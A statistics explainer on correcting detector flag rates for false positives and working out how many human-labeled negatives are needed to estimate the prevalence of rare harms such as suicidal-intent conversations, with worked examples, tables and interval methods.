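# How many human labels it takes to measure a harm detector's false-positive rate

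## What does the false-positive rate have to do with measuring rare harms?

The prevalence of a harm is the share of items in a population that involve it. The items may be chatbot conversations, single messages, posts or views of posts, and the harm may be anything a reviewer can recognise, such as a user planning suicide or an image that breaks a platform's rules. Companies and researchers measure prevalence to learn how common a problem is, whether it is growing and whether a product change reduced it. They can't read millions of conversations themselves, so for most of them they use a detector, which is a program that marks each item as harmful or not. The detector is now often a large language model with written instructions.

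Many of the harms that detectors look for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that conflict with their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

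At rates like these, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### One million items

Take a population of one million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. The prevalence, written π, is 0.1%. A detector flags 90% of the harmful items. That share is its recall, r, which medical writers call sensitivity. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless items, and that share is its false-positive rate, f. (Specificity is the other side of the same number, 1 − f, here 99.9%.)

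| | Harmful | Harmless | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| All items | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate, q, is the share of all items that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%. Reporting it as the prevalence would nearly double the true figure. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because the detector classifies about 99.89% of items correctly, but one that never flagged anything would get about 99.9% right.

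Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 900 out of 1,899, or 47%. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both concern false alarms. The 999 false alarms make up 53% of the flagged items, but the false-positive rate is their share of all 999,000 harmless items, which is 0.1%. Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the detector stays the same. It would be 90% if 1% of the items were harmful and 8% if 0.01% were.

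In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran into an extreme case when they used lists of word patterns to search 1.5 million user messages to chatbots for hostility toward the assistant. The list for identity hate flagged only 0.010% of the messages, or around 150. An AI judge checked 76 of those flags and upheld one. Since nearly every flag was false, f must have been about 0.01%, which would look excellent on its own. But genuine hate aimed at the assistant was even rarer, and Zeng and colleagues treat the category as measurement noise.

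False alarms also affected their overall figure. Their pattern lists and a second detector for harassment together flagged 3.0% of messages. Multiplying the flag rates by the measured precision reduced this to 0.90%, which corrects for false alarms but not for harmful messages that both detectors missed.

### Subtracting the false alarms

A correction that does both needs only the two error rates. Harmful items make up a share π of the population, and the detector flags a share r of them, so they contribute rπ to the flag rate. Harmless items make up the remaining 1 − π and contribute f(1 − π). Together:

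**q = rπ + f(1 − π)**

In the example this is 0.09% + 0.0999% = 0.1899%. Collecting the terms in π gives q = f + (r − f)π, and solving for π gives the confusion-matrix correction:

**π = (q − f) / (r − f)**

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every item were harmless. This is slightly too many, because some items are harmful. Dividing by J = r − f corrects for this and also accounts for the harmful items that the detector missed. J measures how well the detector separates harmful items from harmless ones, and a perfect detector has J = 1. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) is exactly 0.1%.

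Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Machine-learning researchers call the formula adjusted counting, and practitioners have used it since at least the 1960s, according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016).

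Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012), in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*, work through a case with easier numbers. A disease affects 20% of people, and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test is positive for 24% of people, and the formula converts that back to 20%. They also note that the formula can give a negative prevalence. If only 5% of people had tested positive, the result would be (5% − 10%) / 70%, or about −7% (the article misprints it as −48%). This cannot happen with exact inputs and a detector that beats chance, because the flag rate never falls below f. A negative result therefore means that at least one input is wrong, either by chance or because the error rates do not fit the population.

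The correction extends to more than two classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which uses a classifier's confusion matrix: a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. With the two classes harmful and harmless, their equation reads:

```
[   q   ]     [   r       f   ]   [   π   ]
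[       ]  =  [               ] · [       ]
[ 1 − q ]     [ 1 − r   1 − f ]   [ 1 − π ]
```

The top row is the flag-rate equation again, and the bottom row holds the same information for the unflagged items. To find π, one inverts the matrix. Its determinant is r(1 − f) − f(1 − r), which simplifies to r − f, and the top row of the solution is

[(1 − f)q − f(1 − q)] / (r − f) = (q − f) / (r − f).

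So the two-class case of BBSE is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues learned of the earlier work in epidemiology only after submitting their paper. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) place both methods in one family based on the law of total probability, the rule behind the flag-rate equation.

The matrix form also shows when the method fails. If r = f, the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a test is equally likely to come back positive for a healthy person and a sick one. The positive rate is then the same at every prevalence, so it gives no information about prevalence.

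### Borrowing the error rates from another data set

Running the detector over the whole population gives q without any human labels. To measure f and r, reviewers label a smaller validation set. The share of items they judged harmless (the labeled negatives) that the detector flags gives f, and the share of items they judged harmful that it flags gives r. The analyst then applies both rates to the population of interest, where the prevalence is unknown and probably different from that in the validation set.

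This step assumes label shift, which means that harmful items in the new data look like harmful items in the validation set, and harmless items look like harmless ones, so only the mix of the two has changed. In symbols, p(x | y), the distribution of an item's features x given its label y, is the same in both data sets, while p(y) may differ. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which raises the number of patients with the disease but doesn't change how pneumonia looks on a chest X-ray. Under this assumption, a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both data sets, because its output depends only on the item.

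Ziegler and Czyż note that the correction needs less than this, because only the probability of a flag given the true label has to stay fixed. The content can change in other ways as long as f and r do not, though live traffic can break even this weaker condition.

Precision is not stable in this way, as the figures of 90%, 47% and 8% for the same detector show. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by simulating AI judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They held the true share of correct answers at 50% in the data under evaluation and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation set. The confusion-matrix correction stayed unbiased throughout. Other methods were biased, including one that carries over the probability that a verdict is right, which is the counterpart of precision.

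This helps when harm is rare. The validation set does not need the same share of harmful items as the population, so reviewers can fill half of it with harmful examples and still estimate r and f for a population where one item in a thousand is harmful.

### Why false alarms outweigh missed cases

Both kinds of detector error distort the flag rate, but they do so on very different scales. Subtracting the true prevalence from the flag-rate equation gives the error of an uncorrected estimate:

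q − π = f − (1 − r + f)π

Dividing by π turns it into a relative error:

**(q − π) / π = f/π − (1 − r + f)**

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula in describing how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Missed cases lower the estimate by the fraction 1 − r, the share of harmful items that the detector fails to flag. That fraction is the same at every prevalence and cannot exceed 100%. The false-positive rate enters as f/π, which grows without limit as the harm becomes rarer.

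For the running example the formula gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.001), or about +90%. Here is the relative error for the same detector and two variants of it, at several prevalences:

| True prevalence | f = 0.1%, r = 90% | f = 0.1%, r = 50% | f = 0.01%, r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9% | −49% | −10% |
| 1% | 0% | −40% | −9% |
| 0.1% | +90% | +50% | 0% |
| 0.01% | +990% | +950% | +90% |

Cutting recall from 90% to 50% lowers every figure by 40 points. Cutting the false-positive rate f to a tenth of its value removes 90 points of error when prevalence is 0.1% and 900 points when it is 0.01%.

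The zeros in the table occur where false alarms and missed cases happen to cancel. This happens when the prevalence equals f / (1 − r + f), which is 0.99% in the running example. The flag rate overstates the harm below that prevalence and understates it above. With a less accurate detector, the prevalence at which the errors cancel can be much higher. Lee and colleagues plot a judge with f = 30% and r = 90%, whose raw score is too high whenever the true share is below 75%.

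A bad detector can also look accurate because its false positives offset the harms it misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, cutting recall from 90% to 50% reduces the uncorrected estimate's error from +90% to about +50%. A detector that flagged one item in every thousand at random would give exactly the right estimate, but that estimate would still be 0.1% if the harm vanished or grew tenfold.

Raising r usually raises f too, because a detector tuned to catch more harmful items also tends to flag more harmless ones. In the million items, perfect recall would find only 100 more harmful ones, but if the looser setting also doubled f, it would add 999 false alarms. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the instructions to Pinterest's AI labeler to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum. They also check sudden rises in measured prevalence before trusting them, because labeling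 errors inflate the figure for rare harms. Their team publishes the uncorrected figure while f is small relative to it, and as a rule of thumb switches to the corrected one once f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the running example, f is more than half of the flag rate.

The correction removes this bias completely when f and r are exact, but both are estimated from a limited number of labels. In the running example, if we estimated f at 0.15% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.044%, less than half the true value of 0.1%. If we estimated f at 0.05%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.156%. Estimating r at 80% when it is really 90% is a far larger error in percentage points, but it would only raise the corrected prevalence from 0.1% to 0.11%.

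An HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use to teach the method has the same weakness, even though the condition is far more common. Of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1%. The false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. That made f 3.1% and the corrected prevalence 2.4%. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the same formula would have given 5.7%, which is higher than the raw figure. If two had, it would have given about −1%, which is impossible. For a harm that affects one item in a thousand, the margin for error in f is far smaller.

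## How many human-labeled negatives does a usable estimate need?

Suppose a company wants its estimate of a rare harm's prevalence to be within 20% of the true value. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the estimate may fall anywhere from 0.08% to 0.12%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling but not a small change. More exactly, the 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, should extend no further than a fraction ε of the prevalence on either side. Here ε is 20%.

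McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show why the margin of error has to scale with the proportion being estimated. A textbook calculation with a fixed margin of four percentage points gives a sample of 600 items. The usual interval from a sample of that size contains the true proportion 94.5% of the time when that proportion is 10%, but only 45% of the time when it is 0.1%, because more than half of such samples then contain no events and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. They recommend margins between 10% and 50% of the proportion.

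### From a target for prevalence to a target for f

An error in f changes both the numerator and the divisor of the correction. Differentiating π = (q − f) / (r − f) with respect to f gives

dπ/df = −(r − q) / (r − f)² = −(1 − π) / J

where the last step uses r − q = J(1 − π), which follows from the flag-rate equation. Overestimating f by a small amount δ therefore lowers the prevalence estimate by δ(1 − π)/J. To keep that error within επ, the error in f must stay within

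**επJ / (1 − π) ≈ επJ**

In the running example this is 0.2 × 0.1% × 0.899, or 0.018 percentage points. We therefore need enough labels to narrow f, whose true value is 0.1%, to between about 0.082% and 0.118%.

Now let reviewers label n₀ harmless items drawn at random from the population. The share that the detector flags has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n₀), and for a 95% interval the half-width is z = 1.96 times that. Setting the half-width equal to the permitted error and solving for n₀ gives the number of labeled negatives:

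**n₀ ≈ z² f(1 − f)(1 − π)² / (J² ε² π²)**

The running example needs about 118,000 human-labeled negatives. At one minute per label, that is nearly 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one reviewer. This is a minimum because the formula treats q and r as exact, while the full variance formula adds their errors. The formula applies to negatives drawn at random. Some designs largely avoid random sampling by having reviewers check the items that the detector flags.

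The table gives n₀ for a 20% margin and 90% recall. The figures in brackets are the average number of false positives in a sample of that size.

| True prevalence | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 (118) | 1,200 (1.2) | 120 (0.01) |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million (12,000) | 118,000 (118) | 12,000 (1.2) |
| 0.01% | 120 million (1.2 million) | 12 million (12,000) | 1.2 million (119) |

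A tenfold drop in f cuts the number of negatives needed by a factor of ten, but a tenfold drop in prevalence (π) multiplies it by a hundred, because π is squared in the formula. The margin is also squared, so in the running example a 10% margin takes about 474,000 negatives and a 50% margin about 19,000. The entries with only a handful of expected false positives are too optimistic, for reasons explained below.

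Estimating recall takes far fewer labeled examples. The derivative of the corrected prevalence with respect to r is −π/J, so the permitted error in r is εJ, or 18 percentage points. This requires z² r(1 − r) / (J² ε²) labeled positives, or about 11. That number does not depend on prevalence, but finding 11 harmful items by random sampling would take about 11,000 labels. In practice, 11 is a little too few, since the detector would miss only one of them on average. If the detector flags 27 of 30 labeled positives, an exact interval for r runs from 73% to 98%, which gives a corrected prevalence between about 0.092% and 0.122%.

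### Counting false positives

The precision of an estimate of f depends on k, the number of false positives that reviewers find. When f is small, k behaves like a count of rare independent events, with a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative standard error of f is about 1/√k. A thousand negatives at f = 10% and a million at f = 0.01% both yield about 100 false positives, enough to estimate f to within roughly 20% (two standard errors).

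Multiplying the formula for n₀ by f gives the count that the prevalence target requires:

k ≈ (z / εJ)² × (f/π)²

If f equals the prevalence, k is about 118, so that number recurs along the diagonal of the table. k rises to about 475 if f is twice the prevalence and falls to about 30 if f is half of it.

The next table applies this to the running example. In each row the detector flags exactly 0.1% of the labeled negatives, q and r are exact, and the last column shows the corrected prevalence at the two ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval for f, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. The upper limit is the value of f that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or lower, and the lower limit is the value that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or higher.

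| Labeled negatives | False positives | Relative standard error of f | Exact 95% interval for f | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 50% | 0.027% to 0.256% | below zero to 0.181% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.048% to 0.184% | 0.007% to 0.158% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 20% | 0.065% to 0.148% | 0.047% to 0.139% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 14% | 0.074% to 0.132% | 0.065% to 0.129% |
| 118,000 | 118 | 9% | 0.083% to 0.120% | 0.078% to 0.119% |
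| 400,000 | 400 | 5% | 0.090% to 0.110% | 0.089% to 0.111% |

Even 10,000 labels, a large validation set by most standards, are too few here to distinguish a prevalence of 0.16% from one near zero.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses a well-known COVID-19 survey that had this problem with far fewer negatives. In the survey, 50 of 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. The first preprint estimated the test's false-positive rate, f, from 371 samples without antibodies, three of which tested positive. That gives 0.8%, with an exact interval from about 0.2% to 2.3%. The survey's 1.5% falls within that interval, so every positive could have been false. Cai and colleagues' exact interval for the prevalence therefore includes zero. A standard approximation had given 0.2% to 3.5%, which wrongly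 suggested that the data ruled zero out. With the survey's point estimates, the formula for n₀ gives around 16,000 negatives for a 20% margin. The survey's team was already collecting much more data on the test.

### When the formula gives too small a number

The table of sample sizes lists 12,000 negatives for f = 0.01% and a prevalence of 0.1%. A sample of that size contains 1.2 false positives on average, and about 30% of such samples contain none. If a sample contains none, the estimate of f and its estimated standard error are both zero, which would make the correction look perfect. If it contains one, the normal approximation gives f as 0.008% plus or minus 0.016%, an interval that includes impossible negative rates.

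With one false positive in 12,000 negatives, the exact interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.0002% to 0.046%. The flag rate with this more specific detector is almost exactly 0.1%, so the corrected prevalence lies between 0.060% and 0.111%. The target was to come within 20% of the true prevalence, but the lower end is 40% below it. Meeting the target takes about 32,000 negatives, of which the detector would flag about three. The corrected prevalence would then lie between 0.081% and 0.109%.

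The failure can appear suddenly as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% interval contains a true proportion of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval ends just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592.

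Brown and colleagues reject the common textbook rule that permits the normal approximation once the expected number of events reaches five or ten, partly because checking it requires knowing the true proportion. They also prove that with a threshold of five, the true coverage of a 95% interval can drop to 87.5% or lower, even in very large samples. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for one false positive in 12,000 is 0.001% to 0.047%, close to the exact result.

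Exact intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be, so planning with them requires more labels. For a proportion of 0.1% and a relative margin of 40%, McGrath and Burke find that the Clopper–Pearson interval requires 34,000 items and the textbook interval 24,000. The gap shrinks as the count grows. In the running example, keeping the corrected prevalence within 20% requires about 140,000 negatives with an exact interval, instead of 118,000.

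### What a clean sample proves

Sometimes the detector flags none of the labeled negatives. The best estimate of f is then zero, but a positive rate could easily have produced the same result. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in n negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives almost exactly

**f < 3/n**

because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. This is the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use when a trial turns up no cases of a side effect. The medical literature has discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulators' guidance recommends it for side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on the market. The constant depends on the confidence level. It is 4.6 for 99% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out the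 general version for small early trials.

When a harm is rare, a sample with no false alarms may prove little. Under the rule, 300 negatives without a false alarm are compatible with an f of 1%, ten times the prevalence in the running example. Showing that f is below a tenth of that prevalence, or 0.01%, takes 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. Dobi and colleagues start correcting Pinterest's figures when f reaches a tenth of measured prevalence, so publishing an uncorrected estimate with confidence takes roughly 30,000 such negatives when the harm affects one item in a thousand.

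A good detector may still fail this test. If its true f is exactly 0.01%, it has only a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 30,000 negatives. To have an 80% chance, its true f must be below about one in 130,000. If reviewers find one false positive, they need about 47,000 negatives in total to support the same claim, and if they find two, they need about 63,000.

Disease surveillance has the same problem. *The utility of serology for elimination surveillance of trachoma* considers how many children must test negative to show that antibodies to an eye infection are rare. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 368 samples, all negative, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,766, which the paper calls impractical. Both figures are closer to the 3.7/n given by a two-sided 95% interval than to 3/n. If 51 samples are all negative, they show that the rate is below 7%, but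 a single positive among them prevents that conclusion, even though the estimated rate is then only 2%.

### Planning when f is unknown

The sample-size formula contains f, the quantity the labels are meant to measure. For ordinary proportions, planners often avoid this circularity by assuming f is 50%, which maximises f(1 − f). Assuming 50% here, with J unchanged, would give a sample of about 30 million.

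The detector's flag rate is a much better ceiling on f and requires no labels, since it is never below f. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.19%. Planning for an f that high requires about 226,000 negatives, roughly twice the number needed at the true f, but enough to estimate prevalence to within 0.02 percentage points whatever f turns out to be. The ceiling would be far less useful for a detector that flags 5% of items.

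A pilot sample can narrow the range. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random negatives and the detector has flagged ten of them. The exact interval for f runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, and the formula gives 218,000 negatives for the lower limit and 57,000 for the upper. A pilot of 1,000 would be nearly useless, since at the observed rate of 0.1% it would contain no false positives more than a third of the time. Pilot labels still count toward the final total if the sample was random and neither the detector nor the definition of the harm has changed.

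How pessimistic the planning value should be depends on how much worse it is to collect too small a sample than too large a one. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) formalizes this choice. If falling short of the necessary sample is k times as bad as overshooting it by the same amount, the best choice is the k/(1 + k) quantile of the planner's uncertainty. Liu applies this to the share of people who screen positive, with a ratio of three to one, and so plans for the 75th percentile. After ten false positives in 10,000, the same ratio gives a planning value for f of about 0.125% and a sample of about 148,000.

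Dobi and colleagues also use pilots when they start measuring a new type of violation at Pinterest. They take a provisional prevalence from a small pilot or a related policy, then try two sampling methods for a few days at the intended budget. For rare violations, they call the number of positives in the sample "the binding quantity". That count serves a different purpose from the count of false positives, but it limits precision for the same reason.

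### Stopping at a count

Reviewers can also leave the sample size open and keep labeling until they have found a set number of false positives. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling, and Haldane first discussed it in 1945, according to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008). The relative precision of f depends on this number, which reviewers can choose without a prior guess at f. Sampling always ends on a false positive, so the estimate needs a small adjustment. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, give the unbiased version as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k is the number of false positives and n is the number of labeled negatives.

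A guarantee that holds for every possible f requires more false positives than the normal approximation suggests. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves a formula for the number needed to keep the relative error below a chosen limit. For an 18% error in f at 95% confidence, the formula gives 285 false positives, compared with 118 from the normal approximation. Guarantees that limit the absolute error instead can require far more labeled negatives when events are rare. One rule in Wu and Kawai's review, based on Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound for averages of bounded quantities), would require about 57 million negatives in the running example.

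A fixed count of false positives is not quite the right rule for measuring prevalence, however, because it fixes the relative error in f, while the prevalence target limits the absolute error. If f were 1%, reviewers would reach 118 false positives after 11,800 labels, but the uncertainty in f would be about 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence itself. If f were 0.01%, they would need 1.2 million labels to reach 118, although about 32,000 would be enough to meet the prevalence target.

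A better rule uses both the number of false positives, k, and the number of labeled negatives, n. Reviewers can stop once the half-width on f, about z√k/n, is no larger than επJ. In the running example, that happens when n passes about 10,900 × √k, which is about 60,000 labels with 30 false positives, 118,000 with 118, and about 238,000 with 475. Since π is unknown too, the company has to use the lowest prevalence it wants to measure this precisely.

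The rule also needs a minimum sample, because with k = 0 it would stop before anyone had labeled anything. A sensible minimum is 30,000 labeled negatives, given the rule of three. Wu and Kawai describe research showing that stopping rules based on estimated precision can stop sampling too early and produce intervals that miss the true value too often, even when the data meet every ideal assumption. They also warn against stopping at an arbitrary point, particularly when the experimenter can resume later. The team should therefore write down its rule before labeling starts.

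Inverse sampling will usually need a budget cap too, because in its pure form it has no limit on the number of samples. Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, works out the theory for schemes that stop at a target count or a maximum sample size, whichever comes first. When the goal is to estimate prevalence, reaching a well-chosen cap well before the target count means the estimate is already precise enough. For example, if reviewers label 118,000 negatives and find only 40 false positives, the false-positive rate f is about 0.034%, and its absolute error is smaller than the prevalence estimate requires.

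### Sample-size methods for imperfect tests

Epidemiologists have planned prevalence surveys around imperfect tests for decades, and their simplest method treats the error rates as known. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, give the usual formula for the number of people to test, z² q(1 − q) / (J² × half-width²). Ausvet's *Estimating prevalence*, an online calculator for animal-disease surveys, also starts from an assumed sensitivity and specificity. For the running example, the formula gives about 225,000 items for the detector to scan. Scanning them is easy, but the formula does not give the number of human labels needed to estimate f.

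Rahme and colleagues show how much that omission can matter. They were planning a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among pregnant women in Quebec, and wanted a 95% interval ten percentage points wide. With a perfect test they would have needed 384 women. In an earlier study of the real test, all 22 uninfected women had tested negative, but by the exact version of the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 13%. The survey size therefore depended on how they expressed their uncertainty about f before seeing new data. One reasonable choice gave 580 women and another gave 56,506, which they extrapolated from simulations. With twice as much data on the test, in the same proportions, those numbers fell to 385 and 605.

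They also simulated a condition known to affect fewer than 10% of people. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at exactly 90%, intervals from a survey of 1,473 people contained the true prevalence 95% of the time on average. Letting sensitivity vary between 85% and 95% lowered this only slightly, to 94.7%. But letting both rates lie anywhere from 90% to 100% lowered it to 61.8%, even though the test was more accurate on average. A less accurate test can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if its error rates are better known.

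When a test's specificity is poorly known, no survey may be large enough to estimate prevalence precisely. In *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies*, Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues (2004) tried to plan a survey of a parasitic worm infection using a blood test with a specificity somewhere between 36% and 95%. For an interval 20 percentage points wide, the required sample was infinite under all three of their criteria (average coverage, average width, and near-worst-case performance). With a second test added, only the average-width criterion could be met, and it required 32,809 people. They suggest learning more about the test before starting a large survey. Similarly, scanning another ten million conversations with an AI detector cannot make up for a shortage of labeled negatives.

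Liu plans the validation sample as well as the survey. The method is applied to a depression survey in China, where a questionnaire is the detector and the target half-width is two percentage points. The existing validation study had 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. With that sample, even an infinitely large survey could not have brought the half-width below 2.9 points, and about 97% of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Under assumed costs, Liu's preferred plan has a validation sample of 240 people with depression and 4,538 without.

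In simulations, that plan reached the target width only 53% of the time, because it was designed to meet the target on average. Doubling all the sample sizes raised the figure to 100%. In the running example, likewise, about half of all samples of 118,000 negatives will contain more false positives than expected and give a wider interval than planned.

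## How does error in the validation set reach the prevalence estimate?

The sample-size formula accounted for error in the false-positive rate f but treated the flag rate q and recall r as exact. All three are estimates. With a hat marking each estimate, the corrected prevalence is π̂ = (q̂ − f̂) / (r̂ − f̂).

### Adding up three errors

Subtracting the true prevalence from this estimate, and putting both over the same divisor, gives its error:

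**π̂ − π = [q̂ − (1 − π)f̂ − πr̂] / (r̂ − f̂)**

The flag-rate equation implies that the numerator would be zero if all three estimates were exact. The numerator therefore equals the sampling error in q̂, minus (1 − π) times the sampling error in f̂, minus π times the sampling error in r̂. If the three estimates come from separate samples, their errors are independent, and the variance of the numerator is the variance of q̂, plus (1 − π)² times the variance of f̂, plus π² times the variance of r̂.

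The divisor varies too, but much less in relative terms. The delta method, which approximates a curved formula by a straight line near the true values, replaces it with the true J:

**Var(π̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + (1 − π)² Var(f̂) + π² Var(r̂)] / J²**

Each variance on the right has the usual form for a proportion, such as f(1 − f)/n₀ for n₀ labeled negatives. Edwards and colleagues note that Rogan and Gladen gave this three-part formula in 1978.

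Suppose that in the running example the detector scans one million items and reviewers have labeled 5,000 negatives and 200 positives.

| Estimate | Sample | Its standard error | Its weight | Standard error it adds to π̂ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate q̂ | 1,000,000 items | 0.0044% | 1/J = 1.11 | 0.0048% | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate f̂ | 5,000 negatives | 0.045% | (1 − π)/J = 1.11 | 0.050% | 98.8% |
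| Recall r̂ | 200 positives | 2.1% | π/J = 0.0011 | 0.0024% | 0.2% |

The total standard error is 0.050 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 0.1% ± 0.098%. Almost all of that error comes from f̂. Recall has by far the largest standard error, but its weight is a thousandth of the weight on f̂. Labeling another 5,000 negatives would narrow the interval by 29%, but scanning more items would barely change it.

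The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use has the same imbalance. Its corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate f̂ comes from 32 people without HIV, and its error accounts for about 80% of the variance in the corrected prevalence. The usual 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%.

### When the interval misleads

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well when errors are roughly symmetric and the standard error can be estimated well from the sample. With 5,000 negatives and an f of 0.1%, the expected number of false positives is only five, too few for either condition to hold. The table shows the intervals that different false-positive counts would produce if q̂ and r̂ equaled their true values. The true prevalence is 0.1% in every row.

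| False positives in 5,000 | Chance of this count | Estimated prevalence | Delta-method interval | Lang–Reiczigel interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.211% | 0.197% to 0.225% | 0.144% to 0.235% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.189% | 0.143% to 0.234% | 0.105% to 0.231% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.167% | 0.104% to 0.229% | 0.069% to 0.222% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.100% | 0.002% to 0.198% | 0 to 0.186% |
| 10 | 2% | −0.011% | −0.149% to 0.127% | 0 to 0.112% |

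If a sample has too few false positives, f̂ will be too low and the prevalence estimate too high. The standard error will also be too small, because analysts calculate it from f̂, so the delta-method interval is narrowest when the prevalence estimate is most inflated.

About 12% of samples contain two or fewer false positives, and in those samples the whole interval lies above the true prevalence. The whole interval lies below the true prevalence only when a sample contains at least 12 false positives, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true prevalence only about 87% of the time, and nearly all of the intervals that miss it overestimate prevalence.

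The errors are also skewed. The estimate can fall a long way, but it cannot rise much above 0.21%, because f̂ cannot be negative. About 3% of samples contain ten or more false positives, which puts f̂ above the flag rate and makes the estimate negative. The lower limit is negative in nearly 40% of samples. Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for a single figure but biases an average of many estimates upward, because it changes only the low ones.

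The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it too can give a misleadingly narrow interval when reviewers find no false positives. It redraws each sample many times from the observed data, recalculates the prevalence each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the observed data contain no false positives, every redrawn f̂ is zero, so the interval reflects only the small errors in q̂ and r̂. In the running example, it would be close to the first delta-method interval in the table, from about 0.20% to 0.22%, even though the estimate is twice the true prevalence. By contrast, the exact interval for f after 5,000 negatives without a false positive extends to 0.074%, which puts the lower limit for prevalence at 0.129%.

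### Intervals with better coverage

The Lang–Reiczigel interval, published in 2014, makes a small correction to the delta method. Before applying the variance formula, it adds one imaginary flagged item and one unflagged item to each labeled sample. A sample with no false positives then has an f̂ of 1/5,002 and a standard error of about the same size. The method also shifts the interval slightly, but the shift is negligible in the running example. Under the same assumptions as before, coverage in the example rises from 87% to about 95%. In simulations over a wide range of prevalences, error rates and sample sizes, its coverage is also close to 95%, while intervals that treat f and r as known have far lower coverage.

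Adding the imaginary false positive lowers the centre of the interval, so the ordinary corrected estimate is still the better single figure to report. With five real false positives, the centre is 0.078%.

Exact methods use test inversion. The analyst calculates how surprising the observed counts would be at each possible prevalence, and the interval includes every prevalence at which they would not be too surprising. For a single proportion, this gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. The calculation is harder for a corrected prevalence because many combinations of q, f and r produce the same prevalence. An approximate version tests only the combination that best fits the data at each prevalence. A stricter version tests a range of combinations and includes the prevalence if any of them could plausibly have produced the data.

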